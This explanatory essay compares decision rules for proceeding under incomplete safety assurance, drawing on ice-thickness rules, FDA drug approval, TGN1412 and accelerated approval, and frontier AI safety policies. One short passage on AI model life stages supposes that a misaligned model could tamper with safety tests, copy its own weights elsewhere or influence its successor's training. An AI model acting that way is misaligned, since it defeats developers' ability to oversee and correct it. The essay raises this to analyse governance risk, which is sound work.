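# Decision Rules for When Safety Theory Is Mature Enough to Justify Building

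## What must a rule for building under incomplete assurance settle?

People regularly build and use things before anyone can prove them safe. Assurance is justified confidence that a thing is safe enough for a stated use, and it usually grows slowly, through testing and experience that carry their own risks. Many fields therefore rely on a decision rule, which is a stated test for whether to proceed, wait or stop on the available evidence. A gate is a point that work may not pass until it meets a decision rule. Much of the argument about gates concerns safety theory, an account of how a thing can cause harm that predicts its behaviour in untested cases.

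Drugs, structures and AI each have such rules. In the United States a company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. The company must supply "substantial evidence" that the drug is safe and works. *Regulating Ambiguous Risks* (Viscusi and Zeckhauser, 2014) reports that this usually means at least two controlled trials, each with several hundred to 3,000 patients.

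Committees of engineers write structural codes, which set how strong a building or bridge must be relative to the loads it will carry. A committee adds a new material to a code only after accepting the evidence on how it behaves.

Companies that make frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest general capability yet reached, have largely written their own safety policies. Most of these policies are based on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a company must add safeguards or stronger arguments (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*).

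### The six parts of a rule

Deciding whether to walk onto a frozen lake is a smaller version of the same problem. The Minnesota Department of Natural Resources (2023) tells people to stay on shore until there are at least 4 inches of new, clear ice, and adds that no ice is "safe ice". In northern Canada, where trucks cross frozen lakes and rivers every winter, the Government of the Northwest Territories' *Guidelines for Safe Ice Construction* (2015) cover who may drive which vehicles onto which ice, and after what checks.

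A rule for building under incomplete assurance must settle what triggers it, what someone must show, how much risk it tolerates, who bears the burden of proof, who decides, and whether anyone can reverse the decision.

For someone walking onto a lake, the trigger is the first step off the shore. An ice road has several triggers. Crews test the ice before construction equipment goes onto it, and the public may drive on it only after more building and measurement. Someone must also go back and check for cracks if the air temperature falls by more than 20°C within a day. If the trigger comes too late, the rest of the rule is useless, since a walker who first measures the ice in the middle of the lake has already taken the risk.

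On the lake, someone must show that the ice is thick enough, but thickness is only a stand-in for strength. White ice, which forms when snow melts and refreezes, is about half as strong as clear ice, so the department's *General ice thickness guidelines* double every thickness figure for it. In the Northwest Territories, thickness can also vary by as much as 70% of its average over a few hundred metres, and engineers there calculate loads from the thinnest ice they find. Capability thresholds for AI are stand-ins too. Ziosi and colleagues object that these thresholds capture the possibility of harm but often neglect outside factors that affect its likelihood, such as who might want to misuse a model.

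Tolerated risk is the probability and size of harm that a rule accepts. Every thickness on the Minnesota chart implies some chance of drowning, but nobody has written down the number. Aircraft and nuclear regulators do give figures. In US aviation, failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear guidance treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable.

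One possible source for such numbers is accident statistics. Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer who helped found the mathematical analysis of risk, used them in 1969 to look for an answer to the question "How safe is safe enough?", which writers on risk associate with him. He reasoned that the risks a society already lives with show what it will accept. He suggested that the public accepts voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones, and that the acceptable risk of an activity rises with about the third power of its benefit.

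Starr's numbers did not hold up when Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, refitted his data. They found a power of 1.8 for voluntary activities and about 6 for involuntary ones. The involuntary curve rested on four data points, and Starr had placed one of those, natural hazards, arbitrarily along the benefit axis. The two refitted curves crossed, so no single ratio between voluntary and involuntary risk could describe them. Otway and Cohen accepted that choice and personal control matter to people, but they rejected the idea that anyone could derive a general law from the accident records.

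Fischhoff (1994), in *Acceptable Risk*, objected more fundamentally that people accept courses of action that include risks, rather than the risks themselves. Someone who would refuse to cross 4 inches of ice for a stroll might cross it to reach an injured child. On this view, it makes no sense to set a single acceptable level of risk for all technologies, because their benefits differ. Fischhoff proposed that a technology is acceptable if its benefits outweigh its risks for every member of society. This is much stricter than asking whether total benefits exceed total costs, since a large gain for many people cannot justify a net loss for a few. Fischhoff conceded that the rule is hard to apply when a technology exposes millions of people, because nobody can interview them all.

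AI companies increasingly use another measure, marginal risk, which is the risk a product adds to what already exists. But what already exists keeps changing. If each person at the lake asks only whether one more walker adds much to the crowd already on the ice, the answer may be no every time until the ice breaks. Ziosi and colleagues report a similar worry about companies that compare their models with competitors'.

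The burden of proof determines what happens when the evidence is thin. Under the Minnesota advice, a person who has not measured the ice stays off it. If the advice were to walk wherever nobody had found a weak spot, the same person would walk on it. The burden can also shift as evidence comes in. In Fischhoff's scheme, the promoters of a technology that failed the test would have to improve it or argue for an exemption, while opponents of one that passed would have to explain why it should meet a stricter standard.

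A rule must settle who decides. Minnesota leaves the decision to the walker. The department does not measure the ice and tells visitors they are responsible for their own safety. On the Northwest Territories' ice roads, the regional superintendent decides in writing how cautiously to run each road. The difference makes sense because a person walking alone mostly risks their own life, while a road endangers drivers who never saw the measurements.

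Starr held that in a democracy technologists should measure risk and society's representatives should decide how much of it to tolerate. In aviation, for example, the regulator, not the manufacturer, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, use Starr's division to criticise AI companies, which in their view have taken over both roles. The criticism is fair, but where no public body has set an acceptable level of risk, any company that builds has in effect chosen one.

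Reversibility affects how demanding the other parts of the rule need to be. Ice often cracks before it fails, so cracks serve as warnings in the ice-road rules. When large intersecting cracks reach halfway through the ice, engineers consider cutting the permitted load to 75%. When cracks go all the way through, engineers reroute traffic or close the road. These measures don't help if the ice fails without warning, but a rule can let people start on weaker evidence if a warning will come in time and someone will act on it.

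### The two errors

A decision rule can fail by letting people build too early or by making them wait too long. On a frozen lake, going out too early can mean drowning. Waiting too long looks harmless if the walker only wanted to fish, but nearly 70 northern communities can be reached only by air for most of the year and depend on six to eight weeks of winter roads for their annual supply of food, fuel and medicine, according to The Narwhal, a Canadian news outlet. Warm weather rather than excessive caution kept the roads in that report shut, but officials would cut off the same supplies if they closed a road unnecessarily.

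The victims of waiting are harder to see, and the drug literature explains why. When a harmful drug reaches the market, doctors can often trace an injury to it, and reporters can interview the family. When a regulator holds back a useful drug, patients die of the disease they already had, and their relatives may never learn that a treatment existed. The critical essay *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* gives the example of Henry Miller, who led the FDA's review of recombinant human insulin in the early 1980s. His team was ready to recommend approval after four months, at a time when the average review took more than two and a half years. His supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign, because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong.

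The same essay argues that the two errors also differ in how likely they are to be corrected. A bad drug on the market produces complaints, lawsuits and data, which tend to get it withdrawn. A good drug kept off the market usually produces none of these, though AIDS patients, who organised and protested, were a rare exception. The argument is strong where harm appears early and on a small scale, but much weaker where the first failure could be very large, because the correction would then come after most of the damage.

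Viscusi and Zeckhauser express the imbalance as a weight, *w*, on each life that a drug takes, with each life that it saves counted as 1. Someone who wants the best chance of staying alive would set *w* at 1, whereas an agency that fears blame for approvals behaves as if *w* were higher. They think the FDA does this, but they also report that its median time to approve a standard drug fell from 22 months in 1993 to about 12 in 2003. Later research found that the United States no longer clearly lagged behind other countries on average.

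### Understanding and results

Rules also differ in the kind of evidence they require. Some require an understanding of why the thing is safe, including in cases nobody has tried. Others require only results, meaning that people tried the thing and it did well. Footprints across a frozen lake are results, but the Minnesota department warns walkers not to rely on them. Two feet of ice may thin to one inch within a few steps, and the person who left the prints may have been lighter or crossed on a colder day.

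Better results can support a much better rule. In the 1950s Lorne Gold, a scientist at Canada's National Research Council, wanted a way for road users to work out how much weight the ice would bear. Theoretical methods existed, but they were impractical for most users, and some assumed uniform ice without cracks. As Barrette (2015) recounts in *A review of guidelines on ice roads in Canada*, Gold instead collected the pulp and paper industry's records of vehicles and horses that had broken through, and fitted a curve to them:

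P = Ah²

Here P is the allowable load, h is the thickness of the ice, and A is a number from the records. The Minnesota department's *Ice thickness guidelines by weight* set A at 50 when P is in pounds and h is in inches, so 4 inches of ice gives 50 × 16, or 800 pounds. That is several times a person's weight, which leaves a margin for ice that is worse than it looks.

Most Canadian guidelines now use some version of this formula. Its strength is that it is based on how real ice breaks, so it reflects causes of failure that no theorist has listed. But it fails for a parked truck. Under a stationary load, small cracks form and slowly join, and the ice can give way under a weight the formula allows. Gold limited the formula's use to about two hours for this reason. Someone who had only the formula, and no account of how ice deforms, would have had no reason to expect this limit.

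The Northwest Territories' rules combine the two kinds of evidence. For ordinary traffic, engineers use Gold's formula with a value of A that depends on the road and on how closely crews monitor it. With loads in kilograms and thickness in centimetres, A ranges from 4 to 6, so the formula gives 10,000 to 15,000 kg for half a metre of ice. For unusually heavy loads the formula is not enough, and a professional engineer must analyse the stresses in the ice. The rules therefore require more understanding when a load falls outside the record of past crossings.

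Understanding can be incomplete, and even a good understanding does not ensure safe practice. Barrette notes that researchers had not yet determined how much white ice reduces the load a frozen lake can bear, and that official guidelines differ widely on it. Minnesota allows for this uncertainty by recommending twice the thickness for white ice, although Gold's formula calls for only about 1.4 times the thickness if white ice has half the strength. The Northwest Territories government attributes many recent ice failures in Canada to poor control of loads, procedures and inspections rather than to ignorance of how thick the ice was.

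"Mature theory" can therefore mean two different things. It can mean that a long record of success has produced a formula everyone uses, as with Gold's formula. Or it can mean that a safety theory is good enough to predict what happens under loads, speeds and conditions nobody has tried. The difference matters more the less the next case resembles earlier ones, and a frontier model usually goes beyond anything tried before.

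### The stages of an AI model's life

A company trains a frontier model by using computers to adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text and other data well. The company then adjusts the weights further so that the model performs well on tasks that people or programs score. No engineer writes the model's behaviour line by line, so developers learn much of what it can do by testing it during and after training.

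The next stage is internal deployment, in which a company uses its own model, whether or not it also releases it to the public. Employees may have the model write software, run experiments or help build its successor. The company may then release the model, either as a service on computers it controls or as weights that anyone can download. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the most advanced systems often enter internal use first, and outsiders know far less about how companies decide on internal use than about how they decide on release. Some researchers suspect that companies may largely lack formal procedures for deciding on internal use.

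A rule that applies only at release misses several ways harm can begin earlier. Thieves can steal the weights as soon as they exist. An employee can misuse a model before it has its public safeguards. A misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, could also cause harm before any customer uses it. With access to the company's code and computers, it could tamper with safety tests, copy its own weights elsewhere or influence the training of the next model. Some of this could happen during training, if the training tasks let the model act on real computer systems.

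The stages differ in how reversible they are. A company can halt a training run, withdraw a model from its staff or shut down a public service if it notices the problem and still controls every copy. Once the weights have been stolen or published, it can no longer recall them.

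## What must be shown before a drug is given to people and sold?

A company developing a drug in the United States must go to the FDA before testing it in people and again before selling it, and the burden of proof differs between the two. To start human trials, the company sends the FDA its animal results, manufacturing details and trial plan, and it may begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. To sell the drug, it must wait for the agency's approval.

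### The first human dose

A company must choose the first dose to give a healthy volunteer using only animal experiments, laboratory tests on cells and a theory of how the drug acts. The usual US method comes from the FDA's *Estimating the Maximum Safe Starting Dose in Initial Clinical Trials* (2005). The guidance is not binding, and companies may propose other methods.

Toxicologists first look for the highest dose that causes no significant increase in harmful effects compared with a control group of animals. Suppose this no-effect dose is 50 mg per kilogram of body weight in rats. Small animals usually tolerate more of a drug per kilogram than people do, so the FDA converts doses by body surface area rather than weight. Weight divided by surface area comes to about 6 kg per square metre for a rat and 37 for an adult human. The company therefore divides the rat dose by 37/6, or about 6.2:

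50 mg/kg ÷ 6.2 ≈ 8 mg/kg

It then divides again by a safety factor, normally 10:

8 mg/kg ÷ 10 = 0.8 mg/kg

For a 60 kg adult, this gives a maximum first dose of 48 mg. A company that has tested several species repeats the calculation for each and by default uses the lowest human dose.

Both divisors are based a good deal on convention. The surface-area rule comes from work on cancer drugs around 1970, but later analyses of the same drugs found that a slightly different scaling fitted better. That scaling would make the human dose calculated from a rat study about 1.6 times as high. The FDA kept the older rule partly because it gives lower doses and partly because nobody had data showing which rule works best for no-effect doses.

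The FDA describes the factor of 10 as "a historically accepted value". It allows for people being more sensitive than animals, and for harms such as headaches that animals cannot report. The agency advises a larger factor, with the size left to judgement, if toxic effects are irreversible or come without warning, if they rise steeply with dose, if no drug with the same target has been tried in people, or if animals are poor models for testing the drug.

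### The TGN1412 trial

A London trial in March 2006 showed how badly this kind of calculation can fail. It tested TGN1412, an antibody, which is a protein that attaches to one particular molecule. TGN1412 targeted CD28, a receptor on T cells, the white blood cells that direct immune responses. T cells normally need a second signal to switch on, but TGN1412 could activate them through CD28 alone. In animals, it had mainly multiplied the T cells that calm the immune system and had caused no detectable toxic effects.

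Monkeys had tolerated 50 mg/kg. Sims explains in *Calculation of the Minimum Anticipated Biological Effect Level (MABEL)*, part of the drug industry's response to the trial, that this dose converts to 16 mg/kg in people and that the usual safety factor would have allowed a first dose of 1.6 mg/kg. TeGenero, the company behind the drug, chose a much more cautious dose of 0.1 mg/kg, one five-hundredth of the monkeys' dose.

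Six healthy men received the drug and two received a placebo. Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues (2006) treated the six in intensive care and describe their cases in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody*. Staff at the trial unit started the infusions at 8 a.m. and left 10 minutes between volunteers. Severe headaches began 50 to 90 minutes after infusion. At one volunteer every 10 minutes, staff could start five more infusions in 50 minutes, so most of the men had the drug in their blood before anyone could have shown a symptom.

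Within 16 hours all six men were critically ill, with injured lungs, failing kidneys and abnormal clotting. Staff had followed the trial plan and sent the eight-hour blood samples to an outside laboratory, so the doctors did not have the results when they needed them. All six men survived, but two needed intensive organ support, one for 8 days and the other for 16.

They had suffered a cytokine storm, in which immune cells flood the body with signalling proteins. TGN1412 almost certainly set off the storm by activating T cells that remember past infections, which carry CD28 in people. The equivalent cells in the monkeys TeGenero used for safety tests do not carry CD28, so the drug could not attach to them, and a higher dose would probably not have exposed the danger. According to a review titled *TGN1412*, the monkeys did release low levels of cytokines, which was a faint warning. Outsourcing-Pharma's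 *Northwick trial tragedy* (2007) reports that TGN1412 also did not set off a storm in the simple blood tests that government scientists ran when they investigated afterwards.

A calculation from human biology would have given a very different dose. The share of receptors that a drug occupies is roughly

C / (C + K)

where C is the drug's concentration in the blood and K is the concentration at which it occupies half of them. By Sims's figures, 0.1 mg/kg of TGN1412 gives a C of 18.7 nanomoles per litre just after infusion, and K is 1.88. The first dose therefore occupied 18.7/20.6, or about 90%, of the receptors. Sims notes that this might be acceptable for a drug that blocks its receptor, but TGN1412 switched its receptor on. Keeping occupancy below 10% would have meant a dose of about 0.001 mg/kg, a hundredth of what the men received. Experiments published in 2003 pointed the same way.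 They used the mouse antibody from which TGN1412 came, and they imply that about 0.003 mg/kg is enough to make human T cells multiply.

Sims had the benefit of hindsight, and nobody knew exactly how the mouse antibody's potency compared with TGN1412's. Still, the episode illustrates the difference between having good test results and understanding a drug. TeGenero had clean results in monkeys and a large safety factor, but it didn't understand the drug's action well enough to see that monkeys were the wrong animals to test it in.

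European rules changed in response. A British expert group recommended that in similar trials one person should receive the drug first, and that others should wait until any reactions have had time to develop, according to Pharmafile's *Tighter safeguards proposed for high-risk clinical trials*. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) issued a guideline in 2007. It revised the guideline after another trial, in France, killed one healthy volunteer and seriously injured five, according to Van Bael & Bellis' *EMA Revises Guideline on Risk Identification and Mitigation* (2017).

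The EMA's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017) requires companies to estimate both the smallest dose likely to have any biological effect in people and the no-effect dose in animals. Which of these should determine the first dose depends on how well researchers understand the drug's target and how far they can trust the animal data. Healthy volunteers should normally start below the dose at which the drug is likely to work. In each new group, one person takes the drug first, and staff observe them and review the data before dosing the rest.

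The trial plan must also contain stopping rules. For healthy volunteers, dosing stops at once if one person has a serious reaction that the drug may have caused, or if two people in the same group have severe ones. Investigators cannot then simply repeat the dose. They must also set a maximum exposure before the trial starts, and exceeding it requires a formal amendment.

A cautious start only postpones part of the risk because, as Sims points out, rising doses must eventually enter the active range. In the French trial, the injuries occurred in a later group that took repeated doses after smaller amounts had seemed safe. Overall, however, early trials have a good safety record. Over about 50 years, researchers worldwide reported 12 deaths in first-stage trials, five of them possibly due to the drug, or about one death per 500,000 participants.

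### From a few volunteers to thousands

US regulations divide human testing into three phases. Phase 1 usually involves 20 to 80 people, and investigators raise the dose from group to group to learn what people tolerate and how the body handles the drug. Phase 2 involves up to several hundred patients with the disease and gives a first indication of whether the drug works and at what dose. Phase 3 trials usually enrol several hundred to several thousand patients and supply most of the evidence for approval.

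Each phase limits how many people a mistake can hurt while investigators are still learning about the drug. The FDA can halt a trial at any point. Large trials often also have an independent committee that sees the results as they accumulate and can recommend stopping because of harm, clear benefit or a poor chance of learning anything useful. Checking the data repeatedly makes it more likely that a drug will appear to work by chance, so statisticians require stronger evidence of benefit at the early checks than they would in a single final analysis.

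Most drugs fail somewhere along the way. *Challenges of Psychiatry Drug Development and the Role of Human Pharmacology Models* summarises an industry analysis of 7,455 development programmes between 2006 and 2015. The shares that passed each step in that analysis were:

| Step | Share that passed |
| --- | --- |
| Phase 1 | 63.2% |
| Phase 2 | 30.7% |
| Phase 3 | 58.1% |
| FDA review | 85.3% |
| All four | 9.6% |

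In the industry's later figures, for 2011 to 2020, the overall rate fell to 7.9%. Wong, Siah and Lo (2018), in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, thought that earlier estimates suffered from small samples and possible selection bias. They used records on more than 21,000 compounds and estimated a higher overall rate, about 14%, but only 3.4% for cancer drugs.

Companies also drop drugs for commercial reasons, so these figures don't measure scientific error alone. They are still some evidence of how reliable theory is. Nearly every drug that enters phase 1 comes with animal data and a plausible account of how it should help, yet about nine in ten never reach the market. The largest share are dropped in phase 2, where investigators first test that account in a fair number of patients.

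### "Substantial evidence"

From 1938, US law required companies to show that a drug was safe before selling it, but not that it worked. An application took effect automatically unless the FDA objected in time. Congress changed both rules in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, most of them outside the United States. Since then, companies have needed the FDA's explicit approval and "substantial evidence" that the drug is effective.

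The law defines "substantial evidence" of a drug's effectiveness as evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" that would allow qualified experts to conclude fairly that the drug has the effect its maker claims. The company must separately test the drug's safety by all reasonable methods. In practice, the FDA weighs the harms it finds against the benefits, so it can approve a cancer drug with side effects that would be unacceptable in a headache pill.

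The FDA's usual demand for two trials came from the plural "investigations" in the law. The statistical case for it is simple. By convention, a trial counts as positive if a useless drug would produce so large a difference, in either direction, less than 5% of the time. Half of those flukes make the drug look harmful, so a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of looking beneficial. With two independent trials, it has to be lucky twice:

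0.025 × 0.025 = 0.000625, or 0.0625%

That is about one useless drug in 1,600, compared with one in 40 for a single trial. The multiplication holds only if the errors are independent. If both trials compare the drug with an outdated treatment, or both measure something that matters little to patients, both results can be wrong for the same reason.

### The one-trial default

In February 2026 the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, and Vinay Prasad, then head of its centre for biological products, announced that the agency would normally require one such trial. They still expect companies to supply confirmatory evidence alongside it (Prasad and Makary, 2026, *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*). This can be laboratory work on the drug's mechanism, animal models, results with similar drugs or in a related disease, data from ordinary medical care, or a second trial.

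The announcement did not change the law. Congress had allowed approval on one trial plus confirmatory evidence since 1997, as Gibson Dunn's *One and Done* explains, and the FDA had often approved drugs this way. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, examined every novel drug approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that the most common number of supporting studies was one from 2017 onward. Drugs for cancer and rare diseases already tended to be approved on a single trial, according to the health-care journal AJMC, so the new default matters most for common diseases.

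The FDA now needs a reason to ask for a second trial when a company already has a good one, whereas the company used to need a reason not to run it. Prasad and Makary write that the agency may want more trials if, for example, a drug's mechanism is vague, the trial had a weakness, or it measured a short-term outcome or a surrogate endpoint (a measurement, such as tumour size, that stands in for what patients care about).

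They argue for the change partly because a pivotal trial costs an estimated $30 million to $150 million and can take years. They also argue that the old standard suited a time when biologists understood less and companies tested substances with little reason to expect an effect. Researchers can now check whether a drug reaches its target and changes the biology as they predicted. Their example is imatinib, a leukaemia drug that the FDA approved in 2001 based on blood counts. Its mechanism was well understood, and national death rates from the disease fell as doctors adopted it. They add that reviewers can examine a single trial more closely, and that two badly designed trials can give false assurance.

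How much protection the second trial gave depends on how many candidates work in the first place. Suppose 1,000 drugs enter their final trials, and each trial detects a working drug 90% of the time:

| Candidates that work | Positive trials required | Working drugs that pass | Useless drugs that pass | Useless share of all that pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 1 | 450 | 12.5 | 2.7% |
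| 500 | 2 | 405 | 0.3 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 1 | 90 | 22.5 | 20% |
| 100 | 2 | 81 | 0.6 | 0.7% |

If half the candidates work, dropping the second trial lets through about 12 more useless drugs and 45 more useful ones. That looks reasonable, although the acceptable number of false positives also depends on how much each kind of error harms patients. If only one candidate in ten works, a fifth of the drugs that pass a single trial are useless. Prasad and Makary are in effect assuming that modern biology has moved most drugs into the top half of the table.

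The failure rates give them some support, since well over half of drugs passed phase 3 in the industry data. But success rates vary a lot between disease areas. Psychiatric drugs had the lowest phase 2 success rate of the 14 areas, at 24%, and a plausible mechanism probably deserves less weight there than it did for imatinib. Imatinib is also an easy case because its effect was so large. Many drugs for common diseases offer modest benefits, and chance or a small flaw in a trial can more easily produce a result of that size.

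Critics have questioned both the evidence and the process. Kaplan found that as the number of studies per approval fell, the share with industry sponsors rose, which he saw as a concern for safety and effectiveness. Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* that former senior FDA officials objected to how the agency developed and announced the policy. The policy appeared in a medical journal rather than on the FDA's website, and BioSpace's *It's Official* links the dispute to the departure of at least one high-ranking official.

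Prasad and Makary reply that the agency also approved ineffective and dangerous drugs under the two-trial default. This is true, but it does not show that requiring a second trial prevented no such approvals. Their point about design is stronger, because a second trial protects mainly against bad luck. Whether reviewers scrutinise the remaining trial harder will become clear only as drugs approved under the new default build up a record. Companies are already planning around the new default. In December 2026, Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply* treated the standard as settled and advised companies on the extra risk of relying on a single trial.

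### Approval without a known mechanism

Although Prasad and Makary give mechanism more weight, the legal test concerns what a drug does to patients, and a company does not have to know how the drug works. If nobody knows the mechanism, US labelling rules require the company to state this on the label. The label for lithium, which doctors have used for decades to treat bipolar disorder, includes such a statement.

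Randomisation makes this possible. Investigators assign patients by chance to the new drug or to a comparison treatment, so the groups differ only by luck in age, severity of illness and everything else, including factors nobody has thought to measure. If the group given the new drug does better by more than luck can easily explain, the drug is the likely cause, however it works in the body. The conclusion is secure for patients like those in the trial, at the doses and over the period tested. For a much older patient, or for twenty years of use after a one-year trial, doctors have to rely on theory or wait for more results.

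Limits on exposure partly substitute for a safety theory. A dose that turns out to be toxic usually harms only the people who took it. Licensing for AI could not assume that harm would be confined in this way. Investigators can also stop giving the drug, and in most cases it leaves the body within days or weeks.

Even a large trial can miss rare harms. If a drug kills one user in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has about a 74% chance of seeing no such death. If a million people later take the drug, it will kill about 100 of them. Regulators therefore keep monitoring drugs after approval. Doctors and patients report suspected reactions, companies must pass on what they learn, and the FDA can order further studies, add warnings or move to withdraw the drug. Prasad and Makary tied the one-trial default to a new effort to collect data on drugs already in use, which shifts some of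 the checking from before a drug is sold to after.

Researchers cannot run randomised trials of treatments designed for one patient or a handful of people with the same rare mutation. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a "Plausible Mechanism" Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026) describes the draft guidance that the FDA issued for such individualised therapies in February 2026. For these therapies, much of the evidence that large trials provide for other drugs has to come from an understanding of the disease and of how the treatment corrects it.

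## When are drugs approved on less evidence, and how has that turned out?

Some patients will die before a company can finish the trials that the FDA normally wants. The agency's main answer is accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease on evidence that it improves a surrogate endpoint. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to find out whether patients benefit. If they don't, the FDA can withdraw the approval.

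Accelerated approval came out of the AIDS epidemic. HIV kills over several years by destroying white blood cells called CD4 cells. A trial that counted deaths was therefore slow, while one that counted CD4 cells could finish in months. Protesters surrounded the FDA's headquarters in 1988 to demand faster access to treatment. In 1991 the agency approved the AIDS drug didanosine largely on CD4 counts, and it wrote the approach into its regulations the next year. Congress put it into statute in 2012, according to *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021*.

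### The legal steps

The disease must be serious, and the drug should offer a meaningful advantage over existing treatments. The company still has to supply "substantial evidence", but this can be evidence of the drug's effect on the surrogate. The FDA recognises two grades of surrogate, as *A review of evidence supporting amyloid beta reduction as a surrogate endpoint* explains. A measurement known to predict benefit, such as blood pressure for strokes, can support ordinary approval, while one only "reasonably likely" to predict benefit can support accelerated approval.

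The FDA and the company then agree on a confirmatory trial and a date for finishing it. If the trial verifies the benefit, the FDA converts the approval to a regular one. If the trial fails, or the company does not pursue it diligently, the FDA may withdraw the drug or remove the use in question from its label.

For 30 years these last steps were weak. Companies often began selling a drug before starting its confirmatory trial, and a company that opposed withdrawal could demand a formal hearing. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA more power. The agency may now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before approval or within a set time afterwards. Companies must report their progress about every six months, and a company that neglects its trial breaks the law. A shorter procedure replaced the formal hearing. The company receives notice, can meet the commissioner or a delegate, and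 can appeal in writing, and the public can comment. An FDA spokesperson quoted by Medical Xpress (2024) said the changes let the agency withdraw approvals "more quickly".

In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA proposed treating a trial as under way once the company had started enrolling patients, set a realistic completion date and given good reason to expect it to meet that date. The agency can still choose not to require that a trial be under way.

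### The record in cancer

Cancer drugs made up more than 80% of accelerated approvals between 2010 and 2020. The usual surrogate is the response rate, the share of patients whose tumours shrink by a set amount. Tumours rarely shrink by themselves, so a high response rate is good evidence that a drug attacks the cancer, even without a comparison group. It is much weaker evidence that patients live longer, because the tumour may soon grow back or the drug may harm patients.

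*Assessment of the Clinical Benefit of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Gyawali, Hey and Kesselheim, 2019) examined the confirmatory trials for 93 cancer drug approvals granted between 1992 and 2017. The trials found longer survival in 19 cases and an improvement in a surrogate measure in another 39. About half of those 39 trials used the same surrogate as the original approval, so repeating the measurement that had left the benefit in doubt could count as confirming it.

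Three later studies followed overlapping sets of approvals. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) examined whether drugs with more than five years of follow-up had improved survival or quality of life. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) covered the programme's first 30 years. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much life older Americans had gained.

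| Study | Approvals granted | Number | Converted | Withdrawn | Undecided | Shown to help patients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liu and colleagues | 2013–2017 | 46 | 29 | 10 | 7 | 20 (survival or quality of life) |
| Tibau and colleagues | 1992–2022 | 166 | 102 | 30 | 34 | 34 of the 102 converted (survival) |
| Naci and colleagues | 2012–2020 | 90 | 51 | 16 | 23 | 27 (survival) |

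Oncology Nursing News' *Less Than Half of Recently Approved Cancer Drugs Show a Clinical Benefit* reported the first of these results as a 57% failure rate. That figure counts seven drugs whose trials had no results yet as failures. About half of the 39 drugs with results helped. More awkwardly, the FDA converted 29 approvals to regular approval when only 20 drugs had shown a gain in survival or quality of life, so at least nine stayed on the market without showing either.

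Defenders of these conversions can reasonably reply that patients in a comparison group often switch to the new drug when their cancer grows, which can hide a real survival benefit, and that delaying the cancer's growth may be worth something in itself. But this reply doesn't cover every case. Of the 51 converted approvals that Naci and colleagues examined, 15 had survival results that showed no benefit, and another 11 had no usable survival results.

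Withdrawals have been slow. Tibau and colleagues found a median of 3.8 years between approval and withdrawal, and a quarter of the withdrawn uses stayed approved for nearly eight years or more. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* found that 23 withdrawn uses, which the FDA had approved on trials without a comparison group, stayed approved for five years on average and ten at most. It also found that 18 of 67 US cancer drugs still awaiting verification had passed their deadline.

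Withdrawals may be getting faster, though by less than one headline figure suggests. The American Association for Cancer Research's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) cites Liu and colleagues' finding that the time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6 for drugs approved between 2013 and 2017. A drug approved in 2017 could not have been on the market for 9.9 years by 2024, so the comparison omits the slowest withdrawals among the later approvals.

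The benefits were large but very uneven. Naci and colleagues estimated that about 179,000 people on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, took drugs under the 90 approvals before a final decision on them, and that this early access gave them about 76,000 extra years of life. Three approvals for melanoma and lung cancer accounted for 68% of the gain. Another 41 approvals were estimated to add none, and four appeared to shorten life. The researchers counted a drug with no survival data as giving no benefit, so the true total could be higher.

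Patients also spend longer exposed to the weaker drugs. Three of six breast cancer approvals in the study extended survival, and they waited an average of 16.3 months for a final decision. The other three waited 36.4 months. If doctors had started the same number of patients on each drug every month, the share of early patients who received a drug with no survival benefit would have been:

36.4 / (36.4 + 16.3) ≈ 69%

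Half the approvals were good, but more than two-thirds of the early patients would have received drugs from the other half. A rule that lets people start on little evidence therefore has to be judged by how many mistakes result and how long they go uncorrected.

### Whether the surrogate predicts benefit

A surrogate can track a disease closely and still mislead. After a heart attack, patients with irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so in the 1980s doctors gave many of them drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. When researchers ran a randomised trial, 63 of the 755 patients on two such drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo. The drugs had suppressed the irregular beats but caused deaths through another effect. A surrogate is valid only if a drug's effect on it predicts the drug's effect on patients, which a correlation between the surrogate and the disease does not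 establish. AI evaluations face a similar problem when a test score is used as a surrogate for behaviour in the world.

Approval based on a surrogate worked well for the HIV drug indinavir, which blocks an enzyme that the virus needs to reproduce. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in March 1996 because it raised CD4 counts and cut the amount of virus in the blood. A trial in 1,156 patients compared two older drugs with the same two drugs plus indinavir. Investigators stopped the trial in February 1997, when 6% of patients on three drugs had developed AIDS or died, compared with 11% on two.

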